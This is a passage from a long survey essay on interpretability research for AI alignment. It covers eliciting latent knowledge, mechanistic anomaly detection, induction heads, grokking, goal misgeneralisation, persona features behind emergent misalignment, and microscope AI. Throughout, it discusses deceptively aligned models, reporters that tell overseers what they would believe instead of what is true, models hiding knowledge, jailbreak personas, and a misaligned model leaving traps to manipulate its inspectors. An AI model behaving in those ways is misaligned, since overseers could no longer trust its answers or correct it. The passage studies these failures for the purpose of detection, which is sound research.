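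Adam Jermyn and Nicholas Schiefer, and an entrant known as "P", proposed compression. A separate model shortens the predictor's state so that it still contains the answers to many questions but not enough information to reconstruct the video. A simulator that can't tell what the camera shows should struggle to work out what a person would believe. The breaker replies that the compressor could do the simulating itself and store only the person's conclusions, which would take even less space than the facts because everything people wouldn't understand is left out. ARC was unsure whether any real compressor could do this, since the simplest version has to go through every possible world. It thought the proposal did make a bad reporter's job harder.

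Abram Demski proposed testing the reporter by editing the predictor. Someone picks a counterfactual, such as the diamond being gone. A program finds the smallest change to the predictor's state that makes the reporter answer that the diamond is gone, then reruns the later computation. A person judges whether the reporter's other answers still make sense. A bad reporter can pass this test by checking one fixed part of the state. If that part is unaltered, the reporter simulates a person answering questions as usual. If the program has altered it, the reporter treats the alteration as a coded description of the counterfactual and simulates a person answering questions about that. Altering this one part takes a smaller edit than removing the diamond from the predictor's entire representation of the world, so the program will choose it. ARC knew of several other ways to define an intervention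 but didn't think any of them worked.

In the discussion of the results, an ARC researcher wrote that nine months of work had mostly ruled out a simple trick but had not revealed a core obstruction. The researcher put the chance of a complete worst-case solution at perhaps one in three.

### Penalising long explanations

Entry 20 on Nanda's longlist, the one he credits to Tao Lin, appeared a few weeks after the contest closed. It resembles ARC's penalties but measures something else:

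L = L_answers + λ·|E|

Here E is the shortest explanation of the model's behaviour that an interpretability tool can find, and |E| is its length. Lin hoped that models with short explanations would be less likely to contain a simulation of a human, or that the explanation would show the simulation if there was one. Nanda said he didn't understand ELK well enough to comment and referred questions to Lin.

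A commenter asked how this differed from preferring simple models. The reply was that a program is an excellent summary of how it responds to inputs but doesn't explain why it responds that way. For example, a few lines of code can search for positive whole numbers with aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ and n above 2. The reason the search never finds any is Fermat's last theorem, whose proof takes well over a hundred pages.

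Another commenter thought a preference for short explanations might be closer to a penalty on running time. That comparison fails too, because an explanation need not get longer as the number of steps grows. For example, a loop that keeps adding 2 to an even number always ends on an even number, and the same explanation covers ten rounds or ten million.

It remains unclear why short explanations should favour honesty. One defender argued that the honest reporter works by finding the model's concept of some fact X and outputting it, while any other successful reporter must find X and then do something more with it, so its explanation must be longer. The objection was that a human simulator may never use X, because for many facts, predicting what people will say doesn't require it.

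The two sides seem to have different explanations in mind. An explanation of how the simulator arrives at "the diamond is safe" need only mention the predicted video and a model of a person. An explanation of why that answer keeps turning out to be correct in training must also say that the diamond is there and causes the image. Lin's penalty looks promising only if |E| includes this last part. Otherwise, a large predictor could make the translator's explanation longer than the simulator's, and the penalty would fail as ARC's complexity penalty did. Either way, someone would first have to define "explanation" precisely enough for a program to measure one.

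### From what the model knows to why it gives an output

On 25 November 2022, in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, Christiano made explanations of this kind the centre of ARC's plan. He and Mark Xu no longer tried to train a reporter that says what the predictor knows. They wanted to determine whether the predictor had produced a given output for the usual reason. With the SmartVault, the method would work as follows:

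1. The owner collects cases in which the diamond appears to stay in the vault and really does stay there.
2. A program looks for an explanation, in terms of the predictor's weights and these inputs, of why the predictor keeps predicting such a specific pattern: millions of pixels that form a diamond, consistent from every camera and stable over time. For a predictor that models physics, the explanation might be that cameras pick up light reflected from a stable arrangement of atoms.
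3. The AI proposes a new plan, and the predicted video again shows the diamond. The program checks whether the same explanation accounts for it.
4. If it doesn't, the owner rejects the plan.

If a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames, the image stays the same only because the robber built an object that reflects light in the same way. The usual explanation fails because the arrangement of atoms was not stable. It also fails if the robber feeds a recording to the cameras, since they no longer pick up light from the diamond. The owner doesn't need to know which trick the robber used, and nobody has to find a variable that means "diamond".

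This method flags inputs that the model handles in an unusual way, even if they look ordinary, whereas ordinary anomaly detection looks for unusual inputs. Christiano hoped the method would also catch deceptive alignment, because different mechanisms would explain the model's accurate answers in training and its false ones later, even if both involved the same parts of the network. Developers could shut the model down and retrain it on the case that raised the alarm, unless even a temporary shutdown would be disastrous.

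In practice, the diamond will appear safe for many reasons, and the predictor may give tampering a small probability even on clean data. Christiano proposes choosing a number ε larger than the combined share of all bad reasons. Any set of reasons that explains at least 1 − ε of the pattern in training might then be the complete set of good ones. The program raises an alarm if at least one such set fails to explain the new case. The table applies this rule to invented shares.

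| Why the diamond appears safe | Share in training | ε = 0.05% | ε = 0.5% | ε = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody tries to steal it | 92% | No alarm | No alarm | No alarm |
| The vault stops a robber | 7.9% | No alarm | No alarm | Alarm |
| Someone tampers with the sensors | 0.1% | No alarm | Alarm | Alarm |

If ε is 0.5%, a set must explain 99.5% of the pattern. It can leave out tampering but not the vault's defence, as the owner wants. A smaller ε lets tampering through, and a larger one rejects good defences.

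The harder problem is a good plan that works in a new way. If nobody tried to rob the vault during training, a clever defence is as abnormal as a hacked camera, and the owner would reject the plans she built the AI to find. A commenter thought this was the typical important case. Christiano suggested adding a pressure plate under the diamond. A successful defence keeps the diamond in place, which explains both the camera image and the plate's reading. Tampering has to fake each of them, so they don't have a safe diamond as their common cause. He considered this approach plausible for simple kinds of explanation but had mostly set it aside until ARC knew what an explanation was.

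Mechanistic anomaly detection therefore needs something like reverse engineering, but no human has to read the result. Christiano did want interpretability researchers to practise on the same kind of distinction. For example, when a character in a story answers a question wrongly, researchers could test whether their tools can distinguish a model that lacks the answer from one that has it but represents the character as not knowing it. He warned that finding explanations for real models looked difficult and might prove impossible.

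### Looking for truth without labels

In December 2022, Burns, Ye and colleagues, in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to find what a model knows without telling it any answers. Their method, contrast-consistent search, turns each question into two statements, one that answers yes and one that answers no. A linear probe reads the model's internal state for each statement and gives it a probability of being true, p⁺ for yes and p⁻ for no. Training minimises the average of

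[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero if the two probabilities add up to one, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second term keeps the probe from outputting 0.5 for everything. With p⁺ = 0.9 and p⁻ = 0.2, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while it is 0.25 if both probabilities are 0.5.

Burns and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets. Excluding one model that had been trained on most of the datasets, the probe was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers after calibration and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. When the researchers put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt, one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9% accuracy, but the probe stayed above 82%. This looked like a small working example of knowledge that a model has but that doesn't show in its answers.

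A year later, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, showed that the loss has no special connection to knowledge. For any yes-or-no property h of a question, such as whether it contains the letter z, a probe with p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h has a loss of exactly zero. The proof doesn't show that training will find such a probe, so they tested this by adding "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. The probes' accuracy at telling whether a review was positive fell to chance, and many of the probes identified the added word perfectly.

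In another test, the prompt included the opinion of a reviewer called Alice, and the probes learned to predict that opinion. This is the human simulator on a very small scale. Farquhar and colleagues expected later unsupervised methods to have the same difficulty distinguishing a model's knowledge from that of a character it simulates.

### Quirky models and kept secrets

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (2023), Mallen, Brumley and colleagues dropped the goal of working without labels and built a test closer to ARC's problem. They trained 96 models, eight on each of 12 datasets, to answer correctly when the prompt mentioned Alice and to make a systematic mistake when it mentioned Bob. In the addition task, for example, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high. They then trained probes on easy questions that mentioned Alice and tested them on hard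 ones that mentioned Bob, as overseers would have to do if they could check only easy cases.

A probe that followed Bob's mistakes had an AUROC of 0.53, and one that used the correct labels in Alice's prompts reached 0.87. The best probe trained only on easy questions scored 0.79, recovering about 75% of the gap between those two scores. Probes on middle layers tended to predict the correct answer, while those on later layers sometimes predicted the model's output instead. Contrast-consistent search recovered 54% of the gap when trained on the easy questions and only 15% when trained on all of them, so its ability to use unlabelled data did not help.

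Mallen and colleagues also tried a simple anomaly detector. They recorded the probes' readings on Alice's easy questions and measured how far each new reading lay from their average, relative to the usual variation. The detector separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of up to 0.95.

Part of that success may have come from the names. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) replaced Alice and Bob with 16 names each and tested the detectors on names left out of training. Detection became harder on most tasks. The detectors' average AUROC was still 0.86 for a Mistral model and 0.93 for a Llama model on addition, but 0.49 and 0.53 on judging the sentiment of a text, about the same as guessing. No detector worked for every model and task. EleutherAI, the research group behind both studies, had hoped to do better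 with detectors that estimate how much each part of the network affects the answer, but these did not consistently beat detectors that use only activations (*Mechanistic anomaly detection research update*).

The results don't refute Christiano's proposal, because these detectors measure whether the model's internal state is statistically unusual and don't find an explanation of its behaviour. The results do show that this easier substitute is unreliable even when the anomaly is a simple rule that researchers planted.

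More recent work tries to extract information that models have learned to withhold. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained a model to play Taboo by describing a secret word without saying it. The word appeared in neither the prompt nor the training data, so the model had to infer it. The researchers recovered the word with sparse autoencoders and with the logit lens, which shows what word a model would predict if it stopped at an earlier layer. Methods that used only the model's outputs also worked in this proof of concept, so the experiment doesn't show that access to internals was necessary. A single hidden word is also much easier to check than a fact people could not recognise as true.

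Other researchers train models to put the hidden information into words. *Split Personality Training* (2026) describes methods that train a separate decoder to interpret a model's activations, and instead proposes training a second persona inside the model, with direct access to the model's internal states. Both approaches resemble ARC's reporter and face the same difficulty with questions that people can't check.

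### ARC's programme since then

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has moved further from asking a model what it knows. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, in which a researcher speaks only for himself, describes a plan to estimate how often a model would cause a catastrophe and then train the model until the estimate is acceptably low. Testing can't provide that estimate for failures too rare to turn up in a sample.

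ARC therefore looks for ways to calculate a network's average behaviour from its weights, without assuming that unobserved behaviour resembles observed behaviour. Its matching sampling principle is that such a calculation can do at least as well as sampling, on average over random networks of a given design. For one simple type of network, ARC has an algorithm that does better than sampling. It calculates how the distribution of values changes from layer to layer instead of running examples through the network.

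Trained networks are harder because their weights aren't random. ARC hopes to detect structure as training adds it and pass it to the estimator as advice. Watching training matters because the finished weights might be too obfuscated for anyone to recover the algorithm. The researcher concedes that ARC does not yet fully understand even one non-trivial example of turning structure into advice, and says that continued failure would be "a huge red flag".

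Mechanistic anomaly detection is now an optional part of the plan and "mostly on the back burner". The researcher still thinks it would solve deceptive alignment if it worked. Some colleagues remain optimistic, but nobody has formulated the hope as a well-defined mathematical conjecture.

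## Interpretability as an instrument for testing alignment theory

Much of alignment theory rests on guesses about what training produces inside a network. Hubinger and colleagues' account of deceptive alignment, for instance, assumes that training can produce a model with a lasting goal of its own and some ability to plan toward it. In 2022 people had few ways to check such assumptions. Four entries in *A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability* are proposals to check them by looking inside models.

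The force multiplier, the discussion group's favourite, is the most general of the four. Suppose a model wrongly tells a user that a symptom is harmless. It may lack the medical knowledge, it may have the knowledge but have learned that users prefer reassurance, or it may have taken the question for part of a story. The answer is the same in all three cases, but more medical data would fix only the first. A researcher who can see which explanation is right learns more from one experiment than the answer alone could show, and wastes less time on remedies that cannot work.

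The other three entries apply the same idea to larger questions: whether predicted failures occur, what future systems will be like, and when sudden changes will come. Nanda hoped to predict future systems by finding principles like scaling laws, which relate a model's average error to its size and training data.

In all four cases, a finding reduces risk by changing which theories and methods researchers rely on, so that they build later systems more safely. This can fail if the finding is wrong, irrelevant to the dispute, or no longer true of later models.

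### What would count as a test

A finding about a model's internals supports a theory only if a rival theory made that finding less likely. Take the claim that training tends to produce models that search for ways to reach an internal goal. A rival claim is that training produces a collection of goals, each of which certain situations trigger. Both kinds of model could do well in training, and both could contain a representation of the goal, so finding one would settle little. The theories come apart over how the model uses it:

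| Question for researchers | One goal, pursued by search | Several goals, triggered by context |
|---|---|---|
| When does a goal affect behaviour? | In every situation | Only when its trigger is present |
| What happens if they edit the goal? | The model finds routes to the new goal everywhere | Behaviour changes in some situations and not others |
| What happens before the model acts? | It compares possible courses of action | It may go straight from a cue to an action |

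A researcher can weigh interpretability results like any other evidence. Suppose she thinks the two theories are equally likely, and expects an edit to change behaviour everywhere with 80% probability under the first theory and 20% under the second. Seeing that change raises the probability of the first theory from 50% to 80%. A result that is equally likely under both theories leaves it at 50%, however much reverse engineering the result took.

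The commenter on Nanda's list who doubted that deception was the right thing to look for also wanted researchers to run this kind of test. After months of thought, the commenter favoured better prediction of future systems over every other entry on the list. The commenter wrote that researchers should use interpretability to decide between theories of how models generalise and form values, for example by finding out under what conditions a network learns a universal objective rather than objectives that depend on context. A secondary aim was to work out how rewarding particular actions produces particular kinds of thinking.

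The idea of goals triggered by context is central to shard theory, an account of how people and neural networks come to value things. AXRP introduced its June 2023 interview with Quintin Pope, a leading shard theory researcher, with the question of whether superhuman AI would look like "ruthless coherent utility optimization" or "a mishmash of contextually activated desires". The answer matters for deceptive alignment, which requires a lasting goal that a model would lack if all its goals depended on immediate cues.

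### Induction heads and a sudden change in training

The first detailed evidence on sudden change came from induction heads, which continue patterns from earlier in a text. Olsson and colleagues tracked these heads through training, along with in-context learning, the ability to predict a text better after reading more of it. They measured in-context learning as the gap between a model's loss, or prediction error, at the 50th and 500th tokens of a passage. The gap was below 0.15 nats (a unit of information) early in training, then rose to about 0.4. At 0.4 nats, the model gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50, on a geometric average.

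The rise happened between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, perhaps the first 1% or 2% of the run for the large models. Induction heads formed in the same window. The overall loss curve, which otherwise flattened steadily, briefly became steeper. This is remarkable because the curve averages over so many predictions that a skill such as arithmetic would hardly show up on it.

Olsson and colleagues also looked at which predictions changed in the opening of a Harry Potter book. After the transition, a model was better at completing "Dursleys" when the name came up again. It was worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before. A mechanism that copies earlier patterns should produce both the gain and the loss.

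Still, two things that happen together may have a common cause. Perhaps models learn at this point to combine layers in general, and induction heads are only one result. Olsson and colleagues therefore changed the architecture. An induction head normally relies on a head in an earlier layer that tells each token what came before it, so a model with one layer cannot form one. They supplied the missing information by altering the keys, the vectors an attention head uses to decide which tokens to attend to:

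new key at position j = s × (key at j) + (1 − s) × (key at j − 1)

The model learns s, a value between 0 and 1, during training. If induction heads cause the jump in in-context learning, one-layer models should now go through it too, and deeper models might do so earlier. Both happened. This is the strongest evidence that induction heads cause the jump, because the predictions could have failed. The evidence is much weaker for large models, where Olsson and colleagues had only about 15 snapshots of each training run and did not test the effect of removing the heads.

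An outside replication suggests that the explanation was incomplete even for a tiny model. Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research replaced the attention pattern of an induction head in a two-layer model with a simple rule for finding repeats. The rule recovered about 65% of the performance lost by removing the head, and a slightly richer rule recovered another 10%, but neither accounted for the rest.

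Olsson and colleagues drew three connections to safety. Abrupt change makes it harder for researchers and society to prepare, because dangerous behaviour could appear as suddenly as in-context learning did. In-context learning also lets a model behave differently after a long text without any change to its weights. Finally, some researchers had suspected that in-context learning worked by mesa-optimisation, in which the model runs its own optimisation process internally. In small models, induction heads seemed to be the main mechanism instead, and Olsson and colleagues saw no evidence of mesa-optimisers. This removes one reason to suspect a hidden optimiser in those models, although the study did not search for one.

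Induction heads may also explain why one-layer transformers, which lack them, are an exception to a scaling law and follow a different curve from deeper models. This is a modest example of what Nanda hoped for, since knowing the mechanism lets researchers tell where the law should stop applying.

In *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024), Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues held parts of a network's activity fixed throughout training and identified three smaller circuits that interact to produce the sudden change. Their account helps explain why the timing of the change depends on the data. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025), Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues showed mathematically that, in a minimal task, the time until an induction head emerges grows with the square of the context length. They also proved that training stays within a 19-dimensional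 part of the space of possible weights, and found that only three of those dimensions account for the head's emergence.

This is what a forecast of a sudden change would look like, because the timing follows from the set-up instead of from observations of earlier runs. But Muşat and colleagues obtained it for a known circuit in a modified transformer, after many years of research. A developer would want the warning many years earlier in that process, when the circuit was still unknown.

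### Grokking and the progress underneath

In grokking, a network memorises its training examples, does badly on new ones for a long time, and then rather abruptly gets those right as well. Nanda posted an analysis of it in August 2022, five months after his longlist. The full version, *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023), is still one of the clearest cases in which researchers used reverse engineering to decide between theories.

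The task was to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after division by 113, so 100 and 50 make 37. A one-layer transformer was trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon answered all of those correctly, but its accuracy on the remaining pairs climbed to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 passes through the data, or epochs.

Beren Millidge had suggested in 2022 that training might wander at random among solutions that fit the training data until it reached one that generalised. If so, nothing relevant would have to change inside the network before its accuracy on new pairs jumped. Alternatively, the general solution might grow slowly while memorisation still dominated the network's answers. Accuracy on new pairs can't distinguish these explanations, because it stays low until the jump in both.

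Nanda and colleagues therefore worked out what the finished network does. It treats addition as rotation around a circle:

1. It turns each input into a point on the circle by computing cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb), where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number.
2. It combines them with a rule from school trigonometry, cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb), and its counterpart for the sine.
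3. For every possible answer c, it computes cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct.
4. It does this for several values of k and adds up the results.

A full turn around a circle leads back to the starting point, so the network gets the remainder without a separate step. It needs several values of k because one alone leaves near ties. With k = 14, the right answer scores 1 and an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998. The network used five values (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the answer that is wrong by 8 scores about 1.4.

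The explanation held up when the researchers tested it. The loss fell by 70% when they removed every wave from the network's output except those at the five frequencies, so the discarded parts had only been adding noise. Removing the ten directions that carry the five frequencies made the network do worse than uniform guessing.

Knowing the algorithm let the researchers measure how much of it was in place at each point in training. Restricted loss, the network's error when it can use only the five key frequencies, falls as the circular algorithm forms. Excluded loss, its error on the training examples when those frequencies are removed, rises as the network stops relying on memorization.

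| Phase | Epochs | Restricted loss | Excluded loss | Loss on new pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | High | Falls | High |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | Starts to fall | Rises | Still high |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | Keeps falling | Levels off | Drops suddenly |

The network spent about 8,000 epochs building the general algorithm before its accuracy on new pairs improved much. Only the removal of the memorised solution, which had been interfering with the answers, was sudden. The likely cause of the removal is weight decay, a part of training that constantly shrinks the weights. Once the circular algorithm works, it can produce the answers with smaller weights than the memorised solution, so weight decay removes the memorised solution. Networks trained without weight decay or something similar did not grok. For this task, the evidence favours gradual construction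 over random wandering.

Restricted loss would have given thousands of epochs of warning before the transition, but only to someone who already knew which five frequencies to watch, and Nanda and colleagues identified those from the finished network. They acknowledged that they could not predict when the transition would happen. Their measures also apply to a single task and took a great deal of manual work to find.

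### Whether sudden changes are real

Some sudden changes in measured performance come from the choice of metric. If an answer has ten tokens and a model gets each one right independently, raising its accuracy per token from 80% to 95% raises the share of perfect answers from 11% to 60%. Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that the choice of metric explains many reported leaps in language models. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a 2026 survey of mechanistic interpretability, Barez, Wu and colleagues accept that it explains some of them, but point out that sharp transitions also occur in continuous measures, in the loss on individual examples and in internal representations.

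The opposite error is to trust a smooth loss curve. A model may learn many skills abruptly but at different times, and its average loss will still decline smoothly. Most transitions are too small to show up in the overall loss, so Barez and colleagues warn that a curve without bumps is no evidence of gradual learning. They consider sudden transitions important for safety because, if a dangerous ability can appear after a little more training, testing an intermediate version of a model offers limited assurance about the final one.

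Some methods need less advance knowledge than restricted loss does. One groups training examples whose loss falls at the same time, and has identified concepts that a model learned abruptly with no visible sign in the overall loss curve. Another tracks the complexity of each attention head during training. In a two-layer model, it separated heads by the roles they came to play, without anyone specifying those roles, and revealed an undocumented kind of circuit. It takes a lot of compute, and researchers have used it only on toy models. Both methods show changes that have begun or already happened, which helps researchers decide when to pause and inspect the model but is less than Nanda called for in his entry on forecasting.

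### A network that goes for the cheese or the corner

The question about goals was tested directly in 2023. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) had followed up an idea of Hubinger's by training networks to find cheese in mazes where it was always in the upper right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the networks still headed for the corner. This is a real case similar to the hypothetical agent that might be seeking doors or red things.

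Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied a version with 3.5 million parameters, trained with the cheese somewhere in the five-by-five block of squares at the upper right. In new mazes it sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes did not. The researchers collected 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and to the upper-right corner forked, and predicted which one the network would take from three distances: the distance from the corner to the cheese, the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese, and the number of steps from the fork to the cheese. Their predictions were right 82.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for always guessing "cheese".

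On its own, this is only fair evidence for goals triggered by context, because a network with one goal that gave some value to both places, and less to distant ones, would also switch between them. But the straight-line distance to the cheese still predicted the choice after the researchers controlled for the number of steps, which counts against the single-goal explanation. A planner that takes the length of the journey into account should respond to the number of steps, while a drive triggered by nearby cheese could respond to the straight-line distance, even with a wall in between.

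After watching the network's behaviour, the researchers looked inside it to test whether it has a representation of the cheese that guides its moves. They found that 11 of 128 channels about halfway through the network tracked the cheese's position, and they replaced the activity in those channels with activity from another maze. The most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place. This suggests that the channels mostly carry the cheese's position but also something else.

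They could also steer the network by hand. Setting a single number out of 32,768 to a high value often made the network walk to the matching part of the maze as if there were cheese there. Targets far from the usual path to the upper right were harder to reach, and the edit sometimes had no effect, just as real cheese sometimes had none. This matches the right-hand column of the table of rival predictions, where changing a goal alters behaviour in some situations but not others.

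Editing all 11 channels worked slightly better than editing one. Moving the cheese itself worked better still, so Mini and colleagues inferred that the network had other cheese-seeking mechanisms they had not found. Their account of the goal was therefore incomplete, even though the network had less than a thousandth as many parameters as a small modern language model with several billion. The study shows that the network has more than one goal, but leaves open whether it searches for a route to whichever goal is active, which is the other half of the theory.

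### Choosing the rhyme before writing the line

In March 2025 Anthropic's interpretability researchers found evidence that Claude 3.5 Haiku plans ahead when it writes rhyming couplets. Given a first line ending in "grab it", the model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". The couplet would look the same whether the model chose the rhyme first and wrote towards it, or chose each word as it came and looked for a rhyme only at the end.

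The researchers found features for "rabbit" and "habit" active at the end of the first line, before the model had written any of the second. They had expected the model to improvise. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". When they inserted "green", it wrote a line that led up to "green", although that doesn't rhyme. Since the earlier words of the line changed to suit the new ending, the feature was acting as a target, not just a guess about the last word.

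This result from Anthropic is good evidence that a model trained to predict the next word can look beyond it. But the plan covers only about one line, and the prompt asks for a rhyme. Hubinger's proposal for preventing deceptive alignment depends on how far ahead a model can plan. A test of the theory would have to find what determines that distance and whether further training increases it.

### Why narrow training can cause broad misalignment

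The research on personas is the best example so far of the force multiplier. It began with emergent misalignment, the surprising finding that fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, can make it behave harmfully in unrelated areas. Behaviour alone leaves several explanations open. The new training might have weakened earlier safety training in general, or the model might have learned a crude rule such as "give the worse answer". It might also have taken on a character who would write such code, and that character's other habits.

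The distinctive prediction of the character explanation is that the model learned the character from its original training text, before any fine-tuning, and that turning the model's representation of it up or down should change behaviour in many areas at once. OpenAI researchers tested this in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They trained a sparse autoencoder on the internal states of GPT-4o's base model, the version that had only learned to predict text, and looked for entries that could push the ordinary model towards misalignment.

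The most effective entry responded most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters. It also responded to jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's safety training, especially those that try to give the model a different persona. The researchers called it the "toxic persona" feature. They thought it represented a simulated character with consistent traits, rather than a single trait such as rudeness, because it was consistently linked to scenes with distinct characters.

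In the strongest case from 2026, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues extended this to other models and studied where the features come from. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* compared four open-weight models before and after harmful fine-tuning. The fine-tuning strengthened features for jailbreak personas, sarcasm, deception and manipulation, and weakened features for safety and for the model's identity as an assistant. Strengthening individual features made aligned models misaligned in up to 62% of cases. Intervening on individual features in misaligned models brought their rates of misalignment almost back to the original levels.

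Steering works in both directions, so the features are very unlikely to be mere by-products of the misalignment. The result was repeated across four models, so it is unlikely to be an accident of GPT-4o. A persona may not be the whole explanation, however. Barez and colleagues caution that steering is evidence of causal influence but does not by itself reveal the mechanism, because one intervention can affect several features at once. The weakened assistant features also fit the idea that fine-tuning wears away safety training, so both explanations may be partly right.

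Vetter and colleagues then searched a million web documents from an open training corpus for text linked to the features. They found recurring stories about villains, domination and harmful agency. These stories show what the features respond to, and suggest that the models learned the features from such text. Confirming this would require training a model without the stories and checking whether narrow fine-tuning still had the same effect. Barez and colleagues note that researchers rarely run such experiments at realistic scale because of the cost. But training at that scale is possible. In 2026 O'Brien and colleagues trained three models with 6.9 billion parameters on differently filtered data, and removed knowledge that served as a proxy for dangerous biology.

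Although doubts remain, the findings give researchers reason to expect results from watching a handful of features while fine-tuning a model, or from changing the stories in its training data. Researchers would not have got either idea from a list of the model's harmful answers.

### From small models and planted failures to real ones

Understanding a mechanism in a current model helps predict future systems only if the mechanism persists. Barez and colleagues collect evidence that many do not. The components that carry out an algorithm can change during training while the algorithm stays the same. Some induction heads later take on a different role and come to dominate learning from a few examples. In some artificial tasks, in-context learning appears and then disappears while the loss is still falling. An explanation that is right about one training checkpoint may therefore be wrong about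 the next, even within the same model.

General lessons have carried over to other models better than particular circuits have. Researchers have found induction heads in many language models, including GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, but how much these heads contribute in the largest models is still uncertain. Researchers don't expect the five frequencies from modular addition to matter anywhere else. The observation that a mechanism can form well before behaviour changes is much more useful, because it means that a model that behaves well at one checkpoint may already be developing a mechanism for different behaviour.

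As with deception probes, a failure deliberately planted in a model may work very differently from one that arises by itself. *d0themath's shortform*, a thread of brief forum posts, makes this point about planted triggers. A planted failure can show that a tool works, or that training does not remove a certain behaviour once it is there, but not how often the behaviour would arise without being planted.

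The maze network and the persona features are better in this respect. Nobody trained the network to prefer the corner to the cheese, or the models to be harmful in general. But researchers still had to set up unusual situations, with cheese that was never far from the corner or training data that was deliberately bad. These cases show that a known kind of mistake can lead to the failure, but not how often developers make that mistake.

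As with the search for deception, finding no sign of a predicted failure is weak evidence against it unless the method would probably have detected it. Mini and colleagues missed part of the cheese-seeking mechanism in a small network, even though they completely understood the network's task. Researchers who find no internal optimiser in a large model should therefore become only slightly more confident that it has none.

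Researchers can also believe they have found a mechanism that the model doesn't have. In a talk on the grokking work, Nanda warned how easy it is to have "this beautiful story about a model" when the model is doing something boring. The danger is greatest when the story confirms a theory the researcher already holds, and alignment researchers hold strong ones. The smeared keys, the restricted loss and the edited rhyme are persuasive because each experiment could have produced the different result that a rival account predicted.

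## Learning from a model instead of deploying it

Nanda and colleagues worked out the method that a network had learned for modular addition, which nobody had programmed into it. Microscope AI, the last of Olah's four routes, would do the same for subjects people care about more, such as the causes of a disease. Hubinger described the proposal in two steps in his 2020 survey of alignment proposals. Developers first train a model to predict a dataset and use interpretability tools to check that it isn't doing any optimisation of its own. They then use the tools to work out what the model has learned about the data, and people, rather than the model, act on that knowledge.

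Olah credited Cammarata with coining the term, and Shan Carter and Michael Nielsen with deeply influencing the idea. He had earlier compared visualising a network's internals to looking through a telescope, which teaches people about the telescope and, more remarkably, about the stars. He thought that anyone who understood a model must also understand the data it works on.

### Reading a model instead of asking it

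*Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* illustrates the idea with Google Translate. People normally use it to translate sentences, but a linguist could use it as a microscope, looking inside the model to see what it has implicitly learned about the two languages. A system that answers questions, often called an oracle, is instead valuable for its outputs.

In the discussion below the post, Steven Byrnes explained why this might be safer. He thought it mattered that the AI does not model the consequences of its outputs. A system that never considers how people will react to an answer cannot choose the answer to manipulate them. Agents have to model consequences, since a robot can't vacuum a floor without predicting what its motor commands will do. Oracles may or may not model them. An oracle does if it picks answers by their predicted effect on the user's beliefs, even if it aims to make those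 beliefs more accurate.

The only way Byrnes saw to secure the property was for people to build the interface themselves instead of letting training produce it. Interpretability tools applied to a finished model would be such an interface. He hoped they would eventually recover causal relationships as well as features, so that people could ask what would happen if they changed something.

Another commenter thought that developers must give an oracle an incentive to be useful, whereas "microscopes cannot help but understand". The reply was that a microscope needs training too. If it learns by predicting the next word of a text, training rewards it for answering the question "what comes next?" well. An oracle and a microscope could be the same network, used differently after training. This reply is hard to dispute, and it means that a microscope's safety depends heavily on the safety of its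 training.

### Whether the training is safe

Olah believed that reinforcement learning, in which a model acts and learns from rewards, had a much wider range of accident risks than learning from data. Hubinger also thought prediction seemed much safer, though he still had concerns about it. Byrnes thought it was an open question whether any safe procedure existed. He had half-jokingly suggested training the model in encrypted form in an underground bunker, cutting the power, and then digging out the computer to inspect it. Even then, an ambitious misaligned model could have left traps on the hard drive to manipulate whoever read it.

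One commenter suggested telling the model almost nothing about the universe, for instance by training it on an abstract game, so that it could not tailor an attack to humans. Byrnes thought this might be safer but would make the model far less useful, because it wouldn't understand what causes Alzheimer's disease.

Hubinger raised two further doubts. The first came from an argument by Christiano, which suggests that an idealised predictor might contain deceptive optimisers in the limit of perfect prediction. No real computer could run such a predictor, and Hubinger left open whether practical approximations would have the same problem. The second doubt was whether anyone can separate modelling from optimisation. A model that can answer "what is the best action for this agent in this situation?" probably has to search for that action, and a good model of people or companies will contain answers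 to many such questions. Developers would have to exclude that knowledge, obtain it without search, or make the search safe.

Ruling out an optimiser anywhere in a model is demanding because it requires worst-case transparency. Checking a powerful microscope therefore takes much the same tools as auditing a powerful agent. The microscope's one remaining advantage is that developers who find an optimiser can stop without having to work out whether its goal is good.

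### Whether people with a microscope could keep up

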